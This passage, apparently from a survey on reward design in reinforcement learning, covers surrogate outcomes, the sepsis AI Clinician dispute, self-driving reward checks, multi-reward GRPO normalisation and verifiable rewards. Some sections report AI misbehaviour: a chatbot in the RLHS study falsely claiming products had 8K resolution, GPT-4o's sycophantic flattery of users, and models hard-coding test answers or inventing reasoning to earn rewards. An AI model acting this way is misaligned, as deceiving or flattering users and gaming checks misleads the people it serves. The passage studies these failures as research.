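Designers usually arrive at such rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined their latest one this way, and seven had changed it after seeing the agent exploit a loophole.

Booth and colleagues studied the practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The goal is for the agent to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A designer could simply give 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise.

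Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One reward function kept agents fed for an average of 87,000 to 102,000 training steps at 0.8, but 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. A reward function adjusted until it works can therefore stop working when one setting changes.

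The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final reward functions made the right policy optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. The other 53% did not encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing. All but one participant shaped their reward, although a simple unshaped reward would have worked.

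Many participants also overfit, meaning they fitted the reward too closely to one algorithm or its settings. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had abandoned a reward function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This was a fairly low bar, since an average of four more fed steps out of 200 counted as better and each participant's rewards had several chances to reach it. Some gaps were much larger, though. One person abandoned a reward function that scored 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,000 with the same algorithm.

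According to Booth and colleagues, people failed to encode the task mainly because of how they think about reward. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. They therefore set the reward to 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both.

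These rewards rank single moments reasonably, but the algorithm adds them up over time. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart. The agent can eat for about ten steps at 1 point each before it gets thirsty. It then walks nine steps to the water at −1 each and nine steps back at 0.3 each, which totals 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. It earns even less if it gets thirsty again on the way back. The agent earns more, about 0.3 a step, by standing at the water and drinking, but then it never eats.

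Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. The study covers one toy problem and a short session, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects, where people have longer to notice such mistakes. But those projects are also harder, and their designers often have no exact measure of success to check against. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and stays fixed and another that helps the agent learn. Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between fitness and reward.

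### Learning where the credit belongs

Many algorithms avoid hand-written hints by having the agent learn to predict the value V(s) of each state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent calculates:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the result is positive, things are going better than the agent predicted. When a chess program blunders on move 20, its predicted chance of winning can fall at once, so the program can learn to avoid that move without waiting for checkmate. The last two terms have the same form as Ng and colleagues' shaping reward, with a potential that the agent learns for itself.

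Value predictions take time to become useful. In the simplest version, a state's predicted value can change only after the next state's has, so a reward at the end of a 500-step run may take hundreds of runs to affect the prediction for the first state. Other versions update many steps at once, but the updates are noisier.

Return redistribution changes the reward instead. A model learns to predict the late reward from the steps that led up to it, and the agent then receives each step's share immediately. The return is the same as before if the shares add up to the original reward and there is no discounting. When the shares add up to a different total, the agent maximises a learned proxy.

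*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) objects that earlier methods usually treat the late reward as a plain sum, in which every step counts equally. People who judge a whole performance tend to give extra weight to its most striking moments. The paper's model therefore learns how much each step counts, given what came before it. It did better than earlier methods on simulated movement tasks with delays of 5 to 500 steps. The late rewards in these tests came from formulas, not people, so the tests don't show whether the model captures how people judge.

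Both approaches solve credit assignment by learning from outcomes that have already arrived, so a designer whose outcome is five years away cannot yet use them.

### When an early measurement replaces the outcome

Medical researchers have long used surrogates because trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive. The classic warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which reported its main results in 1991. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, as an agent rewarded for regular heartbeats would have learned to do. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs did suppress, then gave some a drug and others a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died, compared with 26 of the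 743 on placebo.

Heartbeat regularity failed as a surrogate even though it predicted death among untreated patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of untreated patients with regular heartbeats die, and 6% of those with many extra beats. If a drug makes every patient's heartbeat regular but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death in some other way, 8% of the patients who take it die.

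In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate needs in order to replace an outcome in a trial:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The last condition is that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. The CAST drugs did not meet it, since patients with equally regular heartbeats were more likely to die if they had taken a drug.

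In reinforcement learning, the policy takes the place of the treatment, so the last condition has to hold for every policy that training might find. That is much more than a trial of one drug can establish. Designers can check whether past policy changes that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome later. This provides useful evidence about similar policies but little about very different ones.

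A video recommender service may want its users to be glad, a year from now, that they subscribed, but it has to choose the next video immediately. It can measure clicks within seconds and viewing time within minutes. In 2012 YouTube moved from ranking videos largely by clicks, which had favoured misleading titles and thumbnails, to ranking them by time watched. It later added viewer satisfaction surveys. Each change removed one way a video could score well without pleasing anyone. Viewing time still counts three hours that a viewer regrets as a success, and a survey on the same evening misses regrets that take longer to form.

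A company can also use its old records to learn which early signals predicted renewals, and reward a combination of them. This helps as long as people respond to the new recommendations as they did to the old ones.

### Treating sepsis for survival

A dispute over the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what happens when designers reward only the late outcome. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented an agent trained on hospital records. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

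The researchers could use survival as the reward because they already knew which patients had survived. Each record covered about 14 four-hour steps on average, and the outcome came after the last one. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 after 14 steps still counts for 87.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the agent also needed short-term rewards, such as one for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level. Without such rewards, they said, it couldn't learn how the drugs and blood pressure are related. Their own version of the agent, built from the records of 5,366 patients, advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. They also pointed out that within a four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and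 recover after treatment, so the record might show a drug given to someone with normal blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that one patient from a different model proved nothing about theirs. They had chosen 90-day survival as the reward because better short-term readings can accompany worse survival. They cite trials in which aiming for better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to more deaths, and note that doctors often give too much fluid to improve the first two. They write that experienced doctors warn their juniors that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy.

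This is a good answer to the proposal that blood pressure should be part of the goal, but it doesn't address the complaint that survival alone gives the agent too little to learn from. Under Ng and colleagues' theorem, a designer could satisfy both sides by using blood pressure as a potential, which would guide learning without changing which policy is best.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) rewarded its agent for the final outcome and also whenever an index of the patient's risk of death fell, and penalized it whenever the index rose. Without discounting, the index rewards add up to the first reading minus the last, so the agent gains nothing by letting a patient get worse and then better. But unless the designer adds the last reading back at the end, the agent can still gain by lowering that reading without saving the patient.

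The two groups also disagreed about whether old records can show that a new policy is better. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Such patients are rare when treatment involves many decisions. If the policy matched the doctors' choices half the time, independently for each decision, only about one patient in 16,000 would match on all 14 decisions.

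By this method, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors, which Jeter and colleagues took as a sign that something was wrong. Komorowski and colleagues explained that only patients who needed no drugs count towards that policy's score, and these were the healthiest. They said their agent didn't benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the agent wasn't simply withholding treatment, but the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been less ill than the rest. Komorowski and colleagues agree that the system needs testing on new patients before anyone uses it.

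*Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the reward function, the length of the time step, the patient data or the random starting point could significantly change the policy of another sepsis agent.

Even Komorowski and colleagues used survival in hospital as a surrogate where their records didn't include 90-day survival. In the records that had both, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so counting only hospital deaths would miss about two in five of the 90-day deaths.

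### Ratings before and after the consequences

When people rate a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation, they have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such ratings teaches a model to raise people's hopes instead of helping them.

In the main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. If the shopper buys a product with the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8.

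Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to play the shopper and provide the feedback. In the immediate-feedback condition, it compared conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. In the other, called hindsight simulation, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. Training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the chatbot said that no product met the requirement.

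Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, using replies generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
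|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with the true score.

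The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the claim may persuade the shopper to buy it, but the simulated television still won't have 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort an outcome that its words can't affect. But the chatbot could learn to recommend products that the simulation overrates, so the simulation's accuracy matters.

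Accurate simulation was easy in the shop because the important consequence was listed in a table of features. To simulate the results of a year of medical advice, a model would have to predict how treatments work, and its mistakes would limit the agent much as an expert's prejudgement does. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight simulation provides a better substitute for a missing outcome, but it doesn't identify which of the agent's earlier actions deserve the credit.

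### Waiting for the real outcome

Longer-horizon training extends each run until the real outcome arrives. For example, a shopping assistant's run could continue until the customer has used the product for a month, and the reward could depend on whether the customer kept it. The designer no longer needs a surrogate, but the agent has to assign credit over a longer run. Value functions and return redistribution can help with that if the discount factor is high enough for the outcome to affect the return from early actions.

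The main problem is that training slows down. If an outcome takes 90 days and each round of training must wait for the previous round's results, a developer gets about four rounds a year. Running thousands of conversations at once gives more evidence in each round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. Byrnes's proposal to reward an agent only after its billion dollars had been in the bank for a while would have the same problem. Training on old records avoids the wait, as it did for sepsis, but the records contain only treatments doctors have already tried.

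## What goes wrong when several outcomes are combined into one score

A designer who cares about several outcomes has to combine them into one score. The score may leave out something important or give the outcomes the wrong weights. It may also combine goals that lose value with delay at different rates, and an agent can then keep postponing the plan it rated highest.

### An outcome the score leaves out

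A recommender system rewarded only for advertising revenue has no incentive to protect anything else its users care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission does serious harm. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward covers only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. Once the robot has used up any spare resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

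One example is a recommender whose designers care about revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of these four values. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The table shows one path the system could take within the limit.

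| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the attributes are squared, so each extra point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Beyond the middle row, each further point of reward requires giving up more than a point of diversity or well-being.

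Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources for something that earns reward, and score higher. They add that this need not be a bad result. In the table, the final state is only about 2 points worse than the start, because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0.

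Their second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Suppose a platform gains revenue equal to the square root of the damage it does to well-being. A quarter-point of damage brings half a point of revenue, which is a net gain. But 100 points of damage bring only 10 points of revenue, and 10,000 points bring 100. The reward keeps rising while the true total falls to −90 and then to −9,900.

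Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete reward pushes the true total below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when returns diminish. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot optimises.

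### Correcting an incomplete score

One remedy is to require the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in reward is a true gain. But in the recommender, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 together uses 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already use the other two, so the robot would do no good, though it would also do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect it to be difficult to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

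Another remedy is to let a person change the reward while the robot works. This fails if the robot can waste resources, for instance by destroying diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. The safest choice is then to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as much as needed to raise a rewarded one.

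The person can then reward whichever attributes currently add the most to true value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, and a little extra budget for either is worth seven times as much as it is for diversity. When all four attributes reach 5, extra budget is worth the same for each, and the person should stop the robot.

Combining the two remedies works better. The person rewards one of the most valuable attributes along with one of the least valuable, and the robot holds the others fixed. Rewarding revenue and well-being moves both to 5, which raises the true total from 16 to 18. Then doing the same with engagement and diversity raises it to 20, the highest total possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state under some further assumptions about diminishing returns.

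A critic could question how far the model applies. The second theorem describes where optimisation eventually leads but not how soon, and a real system may have enough slack to improve every attribute for a long time. The remedies also require the person to judge at every stage how much each attribute is worth, although well-being was missing from the reward because nobody could measure it. Finally, the robot has to change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the person's corrections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state both requirements themselves, and Byrnes's argument about capable planners is a reason to doubt that the second would be met.

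### Weights that make a crash cheap

Including an outcome in the reward doesn't help much if its weight is far too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found many such weights in the 19 papers on self-driving cars mentioned earlier. They propose eight checks for a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the top four in the table is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

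| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about method, with no good reason to think they are harmless |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained agent keeps misbehaving in a way that earns reward |
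| Missing outcomes | Something people care about, such as a smooth ride, has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms partly measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions for ending a run |

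Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely and could calculate the necessary returns for nine. To test whether the reward functions ranked outcomes as people would, they compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return.

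One reward listed in an early draft by Knox and colleagues gives a car up to 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at a moderate speed and takes away 10 points for a collision. About a fifth of a second of good driving therefore offsets the penalty for a crash, while a parked car slowly loses points.

The check on risk measures how often a car could crash before its return dropped below that of staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked, which is close to one of the nine formulas. Ten successful trips cancel out one crash. If each trip is a kilometre long, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 10.5 kilometres per crash. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 kilometres per crash would need a penalty of about 100,000 points.

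Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, to which real-world standards don't apply, but the others were for driving on roads.

These results concern the rewards, and the trained cars may have driven better than a reader would expect from them. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them until they liked the agent's behaviour. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why they found no blatant loopholes. But Booth and colleagues found that rewards adjusted this way can stop working when a setting changes.

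A light penalty for crashing can also be useful early in training. If the penalty is heavy, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent's driving gets better, until it reaches its true weight by the end of training.

Choosing the true weight remains difficult because fines, lost time and prison sentences have no obvious common unit. Adding terms can also misrepresent a single outcome. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, even though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

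### A new signal in an old mixture

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

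Adding a second signal can reduce the first one's influence even if nobody lowers the first one's weight. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 4 and 9. If the designer adds the ratings with a weight of one half, the flattering answer scores higher, 10.5 to 10.

The model did well in OpenAI's tests before the release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, because such trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before the release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later said was the wrong decision. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring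 the previous version on Monday.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment supports that change, because buyers rated the misleading chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought. OpenAI also decided to let bad behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or compare the model with and without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

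### Adding rewards before comparing answers

Developers now often train language models on a sum of rewards, such as one for a correct answer, one for brevity and one for using the right format. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers have to tune each reward's weight by hand and that the rewards may push the model in conflicting directions. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found another problem in the arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method.

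Under GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. The algorithm normalises each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The resulting number, the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer.

Suppose the model answers a question twice, and each answer can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for its format. The table compares two such pairs of answers. The worse answer earns 0 points in both pairs, while the better answer earns 1 point in one pair and 2 in the other.

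| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages if the rewards are added first | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

When the algorithm adds the rewards first, an answer that gets everything right earns no more credit than one that gets half of it right. Its lead is twice as large, but the algorithm divides that lead by the standard deviation, which is also twice as large. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises correctness and format separately and then adds the results, so the fully right answer earns more credit. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow as the designer adds more rewards.

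*BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that, when rewards are added first, two answers with equal weighted totals always get the same advantage if the other answers in the group stay the same, however differently the two earned their points. This could be defended as the purpose of the weights, because a designer who weights correctness and format equally has declared a point of either to be equally good. That defence doesn't cover the pairs in the table, whose totals differ.

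Liu and colleagues tested both methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). On problems from the AIME competition, the model trained with GDPO got 29.4% right and went over the limit 6.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% for GRPO. Before this training, the model got 29.8% right but went over the limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO therefore shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. With larger models its advantage was usually smaller, and on some tests GRPO was slightly more accurate.

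Normalising each reward separately can also lose information, because it gives a trivial difference in one reward the same weight as a large difference in another. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.98 for format, and a second scores 0.1 and 1. Adding the raw scores favours the first answer, 1.88 to 1.10. If the algorithm normalises each reward before adding, the first answer gets 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for format, and the second gets the reverse. Both totals are 0, so the model learns nothing from the large difference in correctness.

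*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by lowering the weight of any reward whose average is already near its maximum. In the example, the format reward averages 0.99 and would lose nearly all its weight, so the correct answer would score higher. The method gave better accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, though each version was trained only once. The method also assumes that a reward far below its maximum can still improve, which may be false.

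Changing the weights can have little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 in a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model still kept its answers short because that was much easier than solving the problems. Only cutting the weight to 0.25 made a clear difference.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the reward for length only to correct answers. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The rule itself now put correctness first, so the designer no longer had to set that priority through the weight. Changing the weight then had a more predictable effect.

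### Goals that fade at different rates

Even with sensible weights, a combined score can go wrong if some goals are more urgent than others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril, in which an agent either works or plays each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5 because future fun counts for little today. Work is worth 0.3 a day, with a discount factor of 0.9 because work done tomorrow is nearly as useful as work done today. The agent values a plan under each goal and adds the results.

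| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It never starts work, and ends up following the plan with the lowest value in the table.

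Adding the two rewards each day and applying one discount factor to the sum would avoid the inconsistency. But the agent would then play every day, whatever the discount factor, because a day of play would earn 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The agent has reason to work only if the future benefits of work are discounted less than those of play.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. No fixed Markov rule for combining goals can meet all of these requirements:

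- The combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
- The agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match its preferences when tomorrow comes.
- If two plans are equally good for every goal, they are equally good overall.
- The rule works for any set of goals, including goals with different discount factors, and every goal has some influence.

The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values. Suppose each day's delay multiplies the value of work by 0.9 and the value of play by 0.5. If two plans tie on play but differ on work, the combined preference between them depends only on work, so a day's delay has to multiply its strength by 0.9. If they tie on work but differ on play, the factor has to be 0.5. No single discount factor can meet both requirements, though the conflict disappears if the goals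 have the same discount factor. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, play and work each satisfy all five conditions for a Markov reward, but their sum violates the fifth.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the agent's history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68. The agent therefore starts work, as it had planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each goal, and including those numbers in the state makes the reward Markov again.

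The drawback of this consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day, which may be unwelcome in a machine that serves people for decades. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old weights fade gradually. In a version of the example where the agent comes to prefer playing once every ten days, under one such rule it plays once, works for 14 days and then adopts the new routine. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200.

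The theorem does not determine what the combined discount factor should be, and Pitis regards that choice as a question of values rather than mathematics. Pitis also says there may be one correct rate for discounting the future. If so, the designer could apply it to every goal and avoid the conflict, but some goals would then no longer match what people say they want.

### Limits in place of weights

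A designer can also state limits instead of setting some of the weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this for non-negotiable requirements, such as a maximum rate of unsafe answers. They point out that sometimes no fixed weight can produce the required result, as with the van that should serve both villages every day. In problems with a suitably simple shape, some weights do produce it, but the designer rarely knows which.

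Finding a workable weight can take a lot of computation, because testing each guess requires a full training run. In one example, researchers wanted to remove at least half of a neural network's connections, and needed seven runs to find a weight that did so without removing far too many. A method that works directly with the limit can do it in one run. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make designers more accountable, because people can see and challenge a decision to raise the permitted rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 2%, while reducing the weight on safety can look like routine tuning.

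The example method still uses weights, but adjusts them during training. If the limit on unsafe answers is 1% and the model gives them 5% of the time, the algorithm raises the weight on safety. When the rate drops below 1%, the algorithm lowers that weight, so the main task counts for more in training.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) combines this method with GRPO. In one test, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava while keeping its battery charged, and the designer sets a 1% target for violations of each rule. If the algorithm adds rewards and penalties before normalising, changing the weight for lava also changes the standard deviation that divides the total, which alters the influence of the battery rule. Normalising each part separately prevents this. Agents trained this way stayed closer to their limits in the grid, in a driving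 benchmark and in mathematics, and did as well or better at the main task.

Limits also have weaknesses. A model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Once the model is well within the limit, the weight can fall to zero, and the model then gets no extra reward for being safer than required. Limits also suit some goals badly. Designers want a model to be as helpful as possible, so they usually maximise helpfulness and limit something else. If there are several goals to maximise, they need weights again to combine them. The method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, sets limits on some objectives but still needs preference weights for the rest.

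Another option is to keep the objectives separate during training and let a person choose among the resulting policies, as Hayes and colleagues proposed for the reservoir. Knox and colleagues think this could suit self-driving cars, but point out that someone must usually still choose how to combine the objectives before the car can drive. They add that most of their checks apply to that choice too.

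Setting a limit also involves a trade-off, even if nobody writes it down. If a limit on collisions adds two minutes to every trip, whoever keeps the limit has accepted longer trips in exchange for fewer collisions. Limits have a practical advantage, because people can often judge a collision rate or a journey time more easily than a weight in a combined score.

For some outcomes, a designer can use a price that public bodies already use. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, or $11.60 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money, so that the outcomes can be added together without separate weights. That would work best for outcomes that people have already largely priced, such as fuel, repairs and injuries, but OpenAI had no such price for the harm of a flattering answer.

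## Whether automatic checks and more capable models close the gap

For some tasks, a designer doesn't need to set a value or a weight, because a program can check whether the result is right. For example, it can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward.

### Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers

When the check uses an answer key, the model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. A test suite runs the model's code on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker reads a proof in a formal language such as Lean and confirms that every step follows by fixed rules of logic.

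*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, did much to popularise such rewards. DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, with two rules. One rewarded correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek chose rules over a learned reward model because it had found that a learned one may be vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining it would have taken more computing and complicated the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

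The two rules left out some qualities people wanted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, and neither rule penalised this. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. It also went back to reward models for general requests, because no simple rule could measure how helpful an answer was.

A test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. Suppose a program has to sort three whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are a million possible inputs, so a suite of 20 tests covers 0.002% of them. A program that stores the 20 expected answers passes every test. A program that sorts correctly except when two numbers are equal also passes if no test contains equal numbers.

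A formal proof that the program sorts correctly covers all million inputs. A flawed argument that might persuade a busy reader gets no reward, because the checker examines every step. Apart from bugs in the checker, the main risk is that the designer asked for a proof of the wrong statement. If the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns 0, 0, 0 satisfies it. The designer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. People can often check such a statement more easily than they can judge whether a test suite is complete, but few everyday tasks have a formal statement.

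Checking only the final answer against an answer key encourages models to guess and to invent the reasoning, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, which matters if people will rely on the reasoning or if guessing works less well on new problems.

### Whether understanding is enough

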